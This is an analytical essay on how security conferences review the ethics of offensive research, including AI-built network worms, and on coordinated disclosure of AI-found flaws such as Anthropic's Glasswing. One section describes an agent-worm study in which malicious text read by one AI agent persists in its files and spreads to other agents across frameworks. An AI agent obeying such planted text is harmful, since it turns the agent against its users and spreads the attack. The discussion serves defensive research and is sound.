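There is a good case for this. Hantke and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2026, about six months before the date on the new call, and heard many complaints. One program chair said of the 2025 requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections on formal grounds. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptography or the analysis of code on one's own computer, didn't need an in-depth ethics discussion. Two junior researchers described copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared this to strict password rules, which lead people to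 choose weaker passwords and reuse them. Two others said that few submissions had raised serious ethical concerns. Reviewers have limited time, and reading boilerplate about a harmless proof leaves them less time to consider a paper about a worm.

The main argument against an optional ethics appendix is that it will not reach authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work, and the worst problems come from those authors. More than half of the 20 interviewees also said that writing an ethics section had helped them think. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the sample was small and everyone in it had agreed to talk about ethics, but the first argument doesn't depend on it.

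It is weaker for capability demonstrations, because someone who has built a worm is unlikely to overlook that it could be dangerous. The Toronto and NYU teams both discussed ethics in their papers. Under the new rule, such papers are more likely to lose detail from their ethics discussions. In 2026, authors had to list the remaining harms and defend the decision to publish. In 2027, they could write a few reassuring lines about a sealed network and address the rest only if a reviewer asked.

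The phrase "established research approaches" could also be a problem, because researchers have been giving language models hacking tools for several years. An author could call the approach established even if a better model had made the result far more dangerous. The chairs' "and/or" seems to cover this case, since a substantive risk is enough without a new method. But the authors are the first to judge whether the risk is substantive, and they have an interest in the answer.

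### Rules at the other three conferences

The current rules of the other conferences differ mainly in who must write about ethics and how directly they address new forms of attack. The table includes USENIX for comparison.

| Conference | Written discussion of ethics | Who examines flagged papers | Instructions that bear on capability demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Encouraged | REC (as of early 2026) | Refers authors to the 2026 guidelines |
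| IEEE S&P 2027 | Required on the submission form, though "None" is a permitted answer | REC drawn from the program committee | Authors of new tools, including new modes of attack, must discuss possible harm in detail |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Ethics Review Board drawn from the program committee | Authors must address the harm from doing and from publishing the research |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns | Track chairs | Follows the USENIX 2026 guidelines |

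IEEE S&P has the most direct rule. Authors who develop new tools or technologies, including "new modes of attack", should discuss in detail whether and how others could use them for harm. The conference's 2025 and 2026 calls for papers did not include this rule. It clearly covers a capability demonstration, even if the authors found no new vulnerability. The specialists who can judge such work may also be doing it themselves. For example, Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the Toronto project, is on the 2027 committee list, though the conference's conflict-of-interest rules would keep him out of any discussion of his own group's paper.

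The NDSS Symposium gives authors more discretion, letting them omit the ethics section if they believe their work raises no ethical issues. They must still anticipate the bad consequences of both conducting and publishing the research, and the conference may reject their paper if they don't, whatever its scientific merit.

ACM CCS requires an ethics section only from papers that raise ethical concerns, and gives human subjects, user data and the analysis of real-world vulnerabilities as examples. This spares most authors from writing one. The conference also expects all authors to consider the potential impact of their work on society. Still, an author who treats the examples as a complete list could conclude that a laboratory demonstration of a worm on simulated machines needs no ethics section, since it might match none of them.

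### Weaknesses that insiders describe

The oldest complaint is that review comes after the work is done. If an experiment has harmed someone, a rejection can only discourage the next team. Three of the junior researchers who spoke to Hantke and colleagues wanted to consult an REC before starting a project, but at least four senior ones said the committees lacked the capacity. Two recalled that such a service had closed because few people used it. One explanation was that authors whose work needs a committee's attention may not have thought about ethics beforehand. The Toronto group sought advice from its university and government bodies before publishing, which suggests that teams with an obviously dangerous project might behave differently.

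Research that others could copy may also be public before review ends. USENIX and IEEE S&P let authors post a preprint while the paper is under review, and NDSS discourages this but does not forbid it. The Toronto paper was public during its review. If a conference had decided that publishing it was unethical, it could have rejected the paper but could not have withdrawn the information. Two interviewees dismissed the worry that authors would take a rejected paper elsewhere, because a lesser publication has little impact and does little for a career. They may be right about academic incentives, but attackers have no reason to care where a paper appeared.

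Another gap is that the REC normally never sees papers that nobody flags. Interviewees worried that reviewers with a technical focus would overlook ethical problems. Such problems can be easy to miss in a capability demonstration in a sealed laboratory, which may involve no human subjects, live systems or unreported vulnerabilities, the features reviewers have learned to look for. A reviewer would probably still notice a worm, but might not flag a modest-looking improvement to an agent harness, even if it made the agent much better at breaking into networks.

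Half of the interviewees complained that the rules change every year, even at the same conference. IEEE S&P required an ethics section in every paper under its 2026 call, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*. For 2027, it moved the requirement to the submission form, with a section in the paper only after acceptance. Authors who take a rejected paper to another conference may have to rewrite their ethics discussion to fit its rules. The committees have changed less. The REC described in IEEE S&P's 2025 call has the same task and the same power to suggest rejection as the one for 2027, and its members have the same background.

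Different committees can also reach different conclusions. One interviewee had seen a paper accepted at one of the four conferences after another had rejected it on ethical grounds. Junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they knew little about how RECs worked and wanted more openness. Between the two submission rounds for the 2026 USENIX conference, its chairs published a report on how they make decisions. However, RECs don't routinely publish their reasoning on individual papers, partly because some of it is sensitive, so a team preparing a capability demonstration may know the rules but not how a committee applied them to earlier demonstrations.

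## What ethics review has decided

The committees rarely publish their reasoning, so outsiders have to judge their record from rejection totals, accepted papers, interviews with reviewers and a few public disputes. In most of those disputes, critics objected to what researchers had done to people during an experiment. Much less is public about how committees treat a paper whose main danger is that somebody might copy its methods.

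### Rejections over missing sections

The best-documented rejections had little to do with anyone's conduct. At USENIX Security 2025, the chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking the submission rules. They gave the figure in a message that Doupé (2025) quotes in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*. The totals that USENIX (2023) and USENIX (2024) published for the two previous years were much lower:

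| USENIX Security | All submissions | Rejected for breaking submission rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,533 | 83 | 5.4% |
| 2024 | 2,276 | 100 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 2,385 | 350 | 14.7% |

The chairs rejected 350 papers in 2025, compared with the roughly 120 they would have rejected if the rate had stayed at about 5%. They rejected 245 in the first of that year's two rounds, more than a fifth of those submitted, and Hantke and colleagues say that missing ethics sections were the main cause. The rate fell to at most about 9% in the second round, when the chairs rejected the other 105, presumably because more authors had noticed the new rule.

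None of this measures how often reviewers judged research to be unethical. The chairs rejected papers that lacked the section without judging whether the research was harmful, so a paper presenting a dangerous tool could pass their check by including one. USENIX left that judgment to the reviewers, whom it asked to evaluate the ethics of every submission that year.

The 2026 rules let USENIX chairs reject papers for inadequate ethics statements as well as missing ones. Chairs have to judge a statement's content to call it inadequate, so a single total for both kinds of rejection would mix decisions about form with judgments about content and be hard to interpret.

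Authors in 2026 also had to attest that they believed their research and their plans for after publication were ethical. The attestation about plans matters for demonstrations of offensive capability because it covers the later release of code, but it records only the authors' own opinion.

### What the committees have reported

USENIX Security's chairs described the work of their research ethics committee (REC) in their messages for 2022, 2023 and 2024. They did not say how many papers reviewers had flagged, or how many the conference had changed or rejected on ethical grounds. In the first message, USENIX (2022), the chairs credited the new committee with helping to establish "consistent ethical norms". Outsiders cannot check that claim without cases or counts.

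The committee shrank from 15 members in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 10 in 2024, while the number of papers under review rose by about half between 2023 and 2024 alone. The committee's workload depended on how many papers reviewers flagged, so these figures don't prove that its members were overstretched.

The 2024 chairs said the ethics committee's concerns could become part of the criteria for revising a paper. A paper can therefore be accepted after an ethics decision that nobody outside the process knows about. If committees have asked authors to cut details that would help attackers, outsiders would not know about those requests either.

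The choice of members suggests which problems the chairs expected. In 2022 they wanted expertise in vulnerability disclosure, human-subjects research, reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it), measurement and "other ethical best practices". They did not mention the risk that other people would misuse published results. Those priorities were reasonable a year after the Linux dispute, but a committee chosen that way might not have included anyone who could judge how much a worm paper might help a criminal.

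### The papers that got through

Accepted papers are better documented, but they show only research that passed review. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 839 of the 1,154 papers from the four main security conferences in 2024. None of the conferences required such a discussion yet. Of the other 315 papers, 270 had a dedicated ethics section and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere.

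Whether a study involved human subjects made the most difference to whether its paper discussed ethics. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038. Most of the papers that didn't discuss ethics reported no specific vulnerability, so the omission was often reasonable.

But Sri Ramulu and colleagues also found that some of these papers present new methods for detecting vulnerabilities, which attackers can use too. Authors whose studies had no participants and no particular flaw to report seem to have felt little need to discuss what others might do with their work.

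Authors who discussed ethics wrote about disclosure far more often than fairness, which came up in only 18 papers. Fairness includes whether vulnerable groups would bear an unequal burden, so reviewers of a worm paper have had few examples of a good answer to that question.

Some authors held back information to protect others. One team did not name the brands of the vulnerable devices it had studied, citing ethical concerns. That was a decision about publication, but readers usually cannot tell from a paper whether its authors thought of such a precaution themselves or a reviewer asked for it.

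### Reviewers who disagree

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, including reviewers, ethics committee members and program chairs. The interviewees strongly wanted research to be ethical, but they were inconsistent in the values they considered, how they reached decisions and what they decided.

Most found ethics hard to define, so they weighed harm against benefit instead. Some applied this to publication as well as to experiments. One said, "There can be harm in what we release," and another thought it might be unethical "to not do a little harm" if a lot of good came of it. Two reviewers could accept both statements and still disagree about a paper about a worm, because neither can measure how much the paper would help an attacker.

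The conferences' instructions did little to help reviewers agree. In their 2024 calls for papers, USENIX Security and NDSS explained how to think about stakeholders and possible harms. IEEE S&P gave detailed guidance on other matters, including disclosure and sensitive data, and ACM CCS gave very little guidance.

These differences may help explain why one conference accepted a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds, though its authors may also have improved it between submissions.

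Ethics review may also be no more inconsistent than the rest of peer review. In a 2022 study, Doupé and colleagues interviewed 21 members of security program committees, and one of the problems they identified was the randomness of reviews. Nineteen of the 21 said they looked for novelty, but a program chair among them called it "definitely subjective". Ethics guidelines are unlikely to make reviewers agree on what is too dangerous to publish if those reviewers can't agree on what is new.

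### Encore

In 2015, Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster published Encore, a method for measuring internet censorship, at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. When someone visited a participating website, code on the page made their browser request material from another site. If the request failed, a censor might be blocking that site. This let the researchers collect measurements from many countries without recruiting volunteers in each.

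The objection was that the experiment might put visitors at risk when they had not chosen to join it. Hantke and colleagues describe the concern as being for users in countries with repressive governments, where requesting a banned page might attract the authorities' attention. Kevin Macnish and Jeroen van der Ham later cited Encore in arguing that institutional review boards (IRBs) lack the technical expertise to review such work.

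SIGCOMM published the Encore paper with a statement on its first page about the ethics of the work. Hantke and colleagues name Encore among the controversies that led security conferences to adopt ethics policies, but do not trace any particular rule to it. The current USENIX rules on live systems would probably apply to a similar experiment.

Hantke and colleagues interviewed security researchers, who disagreed about first-page statements. Some valued them for showing how the committee had reached its decision, or for warning others not to do similar work. Others thought that accepting the paper at all set a bad precedent. One pointed out that people often read the preprint, which doesn't carry the statement.

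### The "hypocrite commits" paper

University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux developers as part of a study, and the dispute over it became public after IEEE S&P had accepted the paper for its 2021 conference. A group of security professionals and academics learned of the acceptance on Twitter from one of the paper's authors and wrote to the program chairs under the heading *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They objected that the researchers appeared to have experimented on human subjects, the open-source developers.

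This question had already come up during peer review. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers had not realised that they were enrolling people in a study, and they contacted their IRB only after being advised to during the review. The reviewers had therefore raised the right question but left the decision to the IRB, which ruled that no human subjects were involved.

Jonker describes the aftermath in *Ethics in CS research*, a lecture on the case. The program committee and the Linux developers both argued about the paper. Linux's technical advisory board and a group of volunteers investigated and removed all the university's contributions, but found that none had been deliberately flawed. The developers banned the university from contributing, and the authors withdrew the paper.

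The Linux volunteers had to check honest work because they could no longer trust its source. This extra work went well beyond the few patches in the experiment, and reviewers could not have estimated it by counting the bugs that reached Linux, because none did.

The authors withdrew the paper, so IEEE S&P never had to publish it or revoke its acceptance. Conferences have since set up RECs and become less willing to treat an IRB's ruling as settling the matter. For 2026, ACM CCS told authors that it did not strictly require IRB approval but wanted them to consider ethics beyond what an IRB asks for.

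### Decisions about publication

Encore and the Minnesota study support the hypothesis that ethics review has mostly policed experiments. Sri Ramulu and colleagues mention two other controversies that also support it. In one, researchers studied a Reddit forum without the participants' consent, and in the other, researchers sent companies deceptive legal requests to see how they would respond. All four studies involved people who had not agreed to take part.

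In a fifth, less clear case, NDSS published a 2021 paper by Konstantinos Solomos and colleagues on tracking people through favicons, the small website icons that browsers store, and attached a statement to its first page. Publishing the technique carried some risk because a dishonest website operator could copy it. But Hantke and colleagues, who cite the paper as an example of ethically controversial work, do not explain what the controversy was, so the case can't be counted as a decision about the danger of publication.

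Public disputes are also a biased sample. The Linux developers could complain because they knew what the researchers had done to them, but people whom criminals might attack next year with a published method don't yet know they will be affected. Public disputes also leave out research that never happened. One senior interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that some questionable studies were possible 15 years ago but that "we can't do them today". Researchers may likewise have dropped dangerous tools because they expected reviewers to object, and no conference would have a record of that.

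Reviewers do police harm from publication when a vendor can fix the flaw, which also qualifies the hypothesis. Hantke and colleagues report that reviewers often find information about disclosure missing. One interviewee called disclosure "probably the one area" where the field has the most experience, and therefore the most potential for rules. An REC chair was willing to reject papers that neglected disclosure if the call for papers had stated the requirement.

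Committees therefore have practice in judging publication, but much of it consists of asking whether the authors told the vendor. One senior interviewee said that ethics discussions were often only about whether authors had dealt with a particular issue, which a reviewer can settle with a question and a short reply. Deciding how much of a worm's design to publish is harder, because evidence that the authors contacted a vendor doesn't settle it.

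The Minnesota case is a rare example of reviewers considering publication itself, and they worried less about publishing a trick they already knew. A committee could make the same argument about a worm, because security experts were not surprised that AI could tailor attacks. However, that argument would support publishing only the result, not how the agent harness works.

### How a committee might treat an AI worm

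If one of these committees reviewed the University of Toronto worm, the members would probably begin with containment and disclosure, where they have the most experience. The Toronto group has good answers to both, because the worm stayed inside the test network and the researchers had no new vulnerability to report.

Outright rejection therefore seems unlikely. Most of the researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues thought that conferences should reject unethically obtained results, even very valuable ones. That principle doesn't cover the more likely problem with a worm paper, which is that researchers carefully obtain a result that others could use to do harm.

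One junior interviewee disagreed with the majority and wanted conferences to publish even tainted work, so that "a lot of brains working together" could find a defence. This argument is stronger for publishing work on a worm than for publishing the Linux study, because nearly everyone who runs a network wants to stop worms. But network owners can defend themselves without the worm's code.

Hantke and colleagues observe that when a conference receives ethically disputed work, the harm to the outside world has already occurred, whether or not the conference accepts the paper. The Linux developers' time, for example, had already been wasted. With a worm that never left the laboratory, however, most of the possible harm would come later from copies. Unlike in the older cases, the committee could therefore prevent some of the harm by having details removed, but only if the authors had not already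 posted them in a preprint.

A first-page statement would be much less useful. It might discourage other academics from building a more dangerous worm, since they care about their reputations and want to publish, but criminals would have no reason to heed it.

The result would probably also vary between conferences. The IEEE S&P rule on new modes of attack would at least give its reviewers a discussion of misuse to assess. At other conferences, more would depend on whether a reviewer raised the issue of misuse.

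Hantke and colleagues recommend publishing anonymised accounts of the papers that research ethics committees have rejected. For offensive capability demonstrations, accounts of the changes committees requested would be more useful, because committees are more likely to request changes than to reject a paper. Conferences would have to write these accounts carefully, since an attacker could learn what to look for from a precise description of what a team removed.

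## Private disclosure to those who can fix the problem

Reviewers who question a decision to publish usually ask whether the authors told the vendor first. The question comes from coordinated disclosure, in which researchers privately tell those who can fix a vulnerability and publish only after a fix or an agreed date.

### From private notice to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets a stranger take over a home router. Coordinated disclosure would then go roughly like this:

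1. Private notice: the researcher sends the manufacturer enough detail to reproduce the flaw, usually with a deadline.
2. Confirmation: the manufacturer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and replies.
3. Fix: its engineers write, test and release a patch.
4. Embargo: from the first notice, both sides keep the details private, often until some time after the patch so that owners can install it.
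5. Publication: the researcher publishes the details, even without a patch if the deadline has passed.

If several manufacturers use the same faulty code, the first to release a patch may reveal the flaw while the others' customers are still exposed. A coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA can contact all of them and arrange a common release date. It can also step in when a manufacturer doesn't reply.

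USENIX expects authors to disclose a vulnerability before they submit the paper, and to report the outcome. Authors who want to wait must argue that the delay is best for users or the public, so wanting the result to be new at the conference would not be enough.

The conference can also hold back an accepted paper until its opening day, which in 2026 was 12 August. Final versions of the first batch of papers were due on 15 January, so a vendor could gain almost seven months to fix the problem. The paper comes out on opening day even if the vendor has not finished the fix.

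### Why companies are shortening their deadlines

The usual deadline in industry has been 90 days. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

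Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a vendor that is making progress ask for 14 more days before disclosure. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details.

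Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

Anthropic and Project Zero both worry about rediscovery, when somebody else finds the same flaw during the embargo. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives this as Anthropic's reason. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, makes the same argument for Project Zero and adds that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

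Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing details of the flaw. Project Zero used to allow 30 days for users to install the patch, but Silvanovich argues that this wait no longer serves its purpose because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues in open-source projects into working exploits. Anthropic's extra 30 days can still protect users from attackers who would not bother to analyze the patch, but there are probably fewer of these attackers each year.

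A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. All its numbers are invented. Let D be the days a vendor needs to fix a flaw after private notice, R the days until attackers find it themselves, and E the length of the embargo. Attackers learn of the flaw after E or R days, whichever is shorter, and users are exposed from then until the fix:

Exposure = max(0, D − min(E, R))

With D = 60, R = 200 and E = 90, the fix arrives before attackers learn of the problem, so exposure is zero. If the researcher publishes immediately, E is 0 and exposure is 60 days.

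Now suppose AI reduces R to 20. A 90-day embargo and a 30-day embargo both leave users exposed for 40 days, because attackers find the flaw on day 20 in either case. The shorter deadline helps only if it makes the vendor work faster. A vendor who finishes in 30 days instead of 60 would reduce the exposure to 10 days. But if R is still 200 and the vendor still needs 60 days, the 30-day deadline creates 30 days of exposure that a 90-day deadline would have avoided.

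The model leaves out the time users take to install a patch. It also treats one attacker's private discovery as equal in harm to publication, which makes embargoes look less useful than they are. Even so, it shows that the new deadlines are based on two assumptions, that rediscovery has become fast and that vendors can speed up.

### Flaws that AI finds in ordinary software

HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that a message is authentic), was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher working with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model took about 60 hours to find and verify an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the estimated computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67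 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. That day it also arranged for the attack to go to the public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency. The next day, the designers announced on the HAWK website that they were withdrawing the scheme. Doubling its parameters would have made it uncompetitive.

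Nobody was using HAWK, so the embargo had no users to protect, but it gave the designers several weeks to examine the attack before they had to respond publicly. Coordinated disclosure worked well here even though the outcome was to abandon the design rather than repair it.

The case is also weak evidence that others may soon rediscover a flaw. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a person reached similar results later the same week. The university doesn't say whether that person had seen Anthropic's attack, so the second result may not have been independent. But Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had been working towards an attack with a colleague, thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing.

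Anthropic's announcement also revealed that a language model had found a flaw in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed, and that the model could look for flaws in other designs. Anthropic gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, but HAWK's designers could do nothing about the model's capability, which remained after HAWK was withdrawn.

Project Glasswing was an attempt to deal with such a capability in advance. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) dates its launch to 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Mythos Preview before the public could use it, so that they could look for flaws in their own code. It did this instead of reporting flaws to vendors one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or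 critical severity by 22 May.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to coordinated disclosure of a capability, and it was possible because Anthropic controlled the model. A university that demonstrates an attack with an open-weight model can't give defenders the model first, because attackers already have it, but it could give defenders an early look at its harness.

Outsiders can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick points out. They can follow the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. Openwall (2026) preserves the count for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November:

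| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later removed many duplicates from its totals, so the columns are not perfectly comparable. The unpatched 88% also includes recent reports whose deadlines have not arrived. Still, maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in eight, and a patch in the project's code does not mean that users have installed it.

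In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, so it is a poor measure of how long most reports wait. Several maintainers had told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

Many maintainers are volunteers. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) recounts that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security operations from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give people a rest, following the example of the project behind curl, a widely used file-transfer tool. The foundation watched for emergencies and none came, so the break seems to have done no harm. But if a 30-day deadline began on the first day of such a break, a project would have only about ten days left after the break, or a little over three weeks with Anthropic's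 extension.

Some of the workload comes from checking reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Outside security firms checked the rest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's open-source scanner for shifting this work to maintainers, and notes that curl decided 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

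VulnCheck, a security company, is less fair when it says Anthropic has 37,966 "reported findings" and only 217 are fixed. The larger number counts every candidate flaw the models produced, before anyone checked them. The 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while its dashboard shows 629 patched flaws. The complaint about workload doesn't depend on these numbers.

Anthropic responds by agreeing on a pace with any project before sending it many reports. This is considerate, but it leaves Anthropic aware of real flaws that the maintainers don't know about. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had passed on 1,862 of them. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are waiting because of limited capacity. The USENIX rule would require authors in this position to justify the delay.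 They could reasonably argue that sending reports nobody has time to read wouldn't protect anyone, but attackers could find any of those flaws in the meantime.

The security writer Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. The company's ledger is a partial answer. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, before it publishes the description. Anyone can later recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the description, but the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

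For flaws in ordinary software, coordinated disclosure still goes to the right people, but there may be too few of them. The figures give little reason to assume that maintainers can work faster.

### Flaws in AI products

Researchers also use the word "worm" for attacks that exploit a flaw in an AI product. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied three open-source agent frameworks, ready-made software for building AI assistants. They found that malicious text read by one agent could persist in its stored files, influence its later actions and spread to other agents. The text crossed between different frameworks in a chain of three hops, and nobody had to click on anything after the first message.

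Unlike the Toronto worm, this one depends on how particular products handle stored text, which their developers can change. Zha and Wang also designed a defence that blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated while letting the agents do their ordinary work.

The researchers told the maintainers of all three frameworks about the flaw before releasing the preprint, which calls the products Frameworks A, B and C. The preprint describes the type of flaw, the method of analysis, the overall results and the defence. The researchers are withholding the product names, versions, affected files, attack text and scripts until mitigations are available or an agreed date arrives.

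An ordinary embargo would have delayed the whole paper. By publishing part of it, Zha and Wang let developers of other frameworks check their own products and adopt the defence, but also told attackers roughly where to look. Readers may also be able to identify the three anonymised products, because the preprint names real products as examples of the general design without saying whether they are among the three.

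Three private notices may not be enough, either. The analysis tool works from any framework's source code, and in all three frameworks it found files that an attacker could use, 31 in total. Other frameworks built similarly probably have the same weakness, and their maintainers received no private warning. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic aims to inform every affected maintainer before a finding of this kind becomes public. A coordinator could do the same for a university team that doesn't know whom to contact.

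*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general way to report flaws in AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of engagement. AI companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who reported in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

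That last part matters most for AI products, because responsibility for one assistant may be divided among the company that trained the model, the company that wrote the harness and the business that combined them. The proposal would help a researcher who has found a flaw but doesn't know which of them can fix it. It would help less with a capability demonstration, which none of them could fix.

### A worm with no vendor to tell

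The people who can defend against the Toronto worm are more or less everyone who runs a network, so notifying all of them would amount to publication.

The model therefore needs a different formula. If defenders hear nothing until publication, they start work on day E and finish on day E + D. Attackers still learn the method on day E or day R, whichever comes first, so:

Exposure = D + max(0, E − R)

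Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good defences take 700 days and attackers would discover the method themselves after 150:

| What the researchers do | Days of exposure |
|---|---|
| Publish everything immediately | 700 |
| Keep everything secret for 90 days, then publish | 700 |
| Keep everything secret for 200 days, then publish | 750 |
| Warn defenders immediately, but withhold the method for 200 days | 550 |

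A 90-day embargo delays the exposure but doesn't shorten it. A 200-day embargo lengthens it, because attackers have the method for the last 50 days, before defenders have started work. The delay could still help if networks were becoming safer for other reasons, but the embargo would not be the cause of that improvement.

Exposure is lower in the last row because defenders start on day 0 and attackers can't start until day 150. This result depends on a warning being enough for defenders to begin work and not helping attackers. The second assumption is doubtful, since knowing that something is possible encourages people to try it. But even if the warning reduced R from 150 days to 100, exposure would be 600 days, still less than if everything were published immediately.

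The 700 days are the least realistic part of the example, because no vendor can estimate when defences against a capability will be ready.

### Why publication may help defenders less in AI

AI researchers borrowed the language of coordinated disclosure well before they built worms. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term for telling a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics of the delay used security arguments too. One of two master's students who had reproduced the model objected that software embargoes often lasted only about a month.

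Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that both sides were relying on rules from a field with unusual advantages. They asked how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and compared software flaws with AI research on the factors that decide this:

| Factor | Software flaws | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states might, but many other attackers could not |
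| Can attackers use what is published? | Almost anyone can, if it includes a ready-made exploit | It depends on whether the authors release ideas, code or a trained model |
| Would defenders know anyway? | Often not, since there are many hidden flaws | Large technology companies might, and obvious misuse needs no announcement |
| Is there an effective solution? | A patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw | Often only partial, because misuse exploits social habits and can evade detection |
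| Can the solution reach everyone? | Yes, through automatic updates | Only slowly, if people and institutions have to change how they behave |

They also considered how many people would work on a solution after publication, which varies from case to case. Their main example of a social habit was trusting a familiar voice. Criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Software to detect fake voices might exist, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls.

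Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not a complete argument for secrecy.

The argument needs adjusting for an AI worm, which attacks computers rather than social habits. Its victims can install patches, change default passwords and separate their machines, and these measures work. But it is hard to get everyone to adopt them, because no company can improve the way every network is run through an automatic update.

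One of Shevlane and Dafoe's other examples is closer to this. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publication was normal by the standards of computer security. Software flaws can often be fixed with a downloaded patch, but the only complete remedy for this one was to replace the lock system in each building.

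Their comparison is also relevant to the Toronto group's argument that criminals and hostile states are probably building such worms already. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a paper most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to have done the work themselves. A state with its own experts would gain little from the details of the Toronto harness, while a moderately skilled ransomware gang might gain a great deal. They also reject the excuse that another research group would soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

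The software column is less accurate than it was in 2020. Shevlane and Dafoe could assume that patches were often easy to create, but Glasswing's maintainers have a long queue of flaws to fix. In that respect software has become more like their description of AI. Rediscovery has probably become faster too, which weakens the case for secrecy, but the backlog of fixes weakens the case for disclosure. The security conferences' traditional preference for disclosure is therefore less well supported than it was, even for the flaws it was designed for.

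### Warning defenders when there is no patch

The natural reply to Shevlane and Dafoe is that defenders need to know about a threat even if nobody can patch it. During Glasswing, Anthropic advised network owners to adopt stricter default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, because these improve security without depending on any single patch arriving in time. Network owners could use the same measures against a worm that chooses a new attack for each machine, and they have more reason to hurry if they know such a worm works.

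Security researchers already issue warnings before a patch exists. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publicly name the vendor and product and give the date the disclosure deadline expired, but would withhold the technical details. Researchers can therefore warn the public before explaining the method, even for ordinary flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that some warnings achieve little. Defenders don't need to hear about a misuse that is already obvious. If there is no good solution, telling users to protect themselves just leaves them to deal with the problem. Warnings can also do harm, as when constant talk of fake text makes people distrust true reports.

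These objections are weaker for the Toronto worm than for fake text. The worm's success was new information for people who had relied on earlier evaluations of small models, and network owners can do something useful in response.

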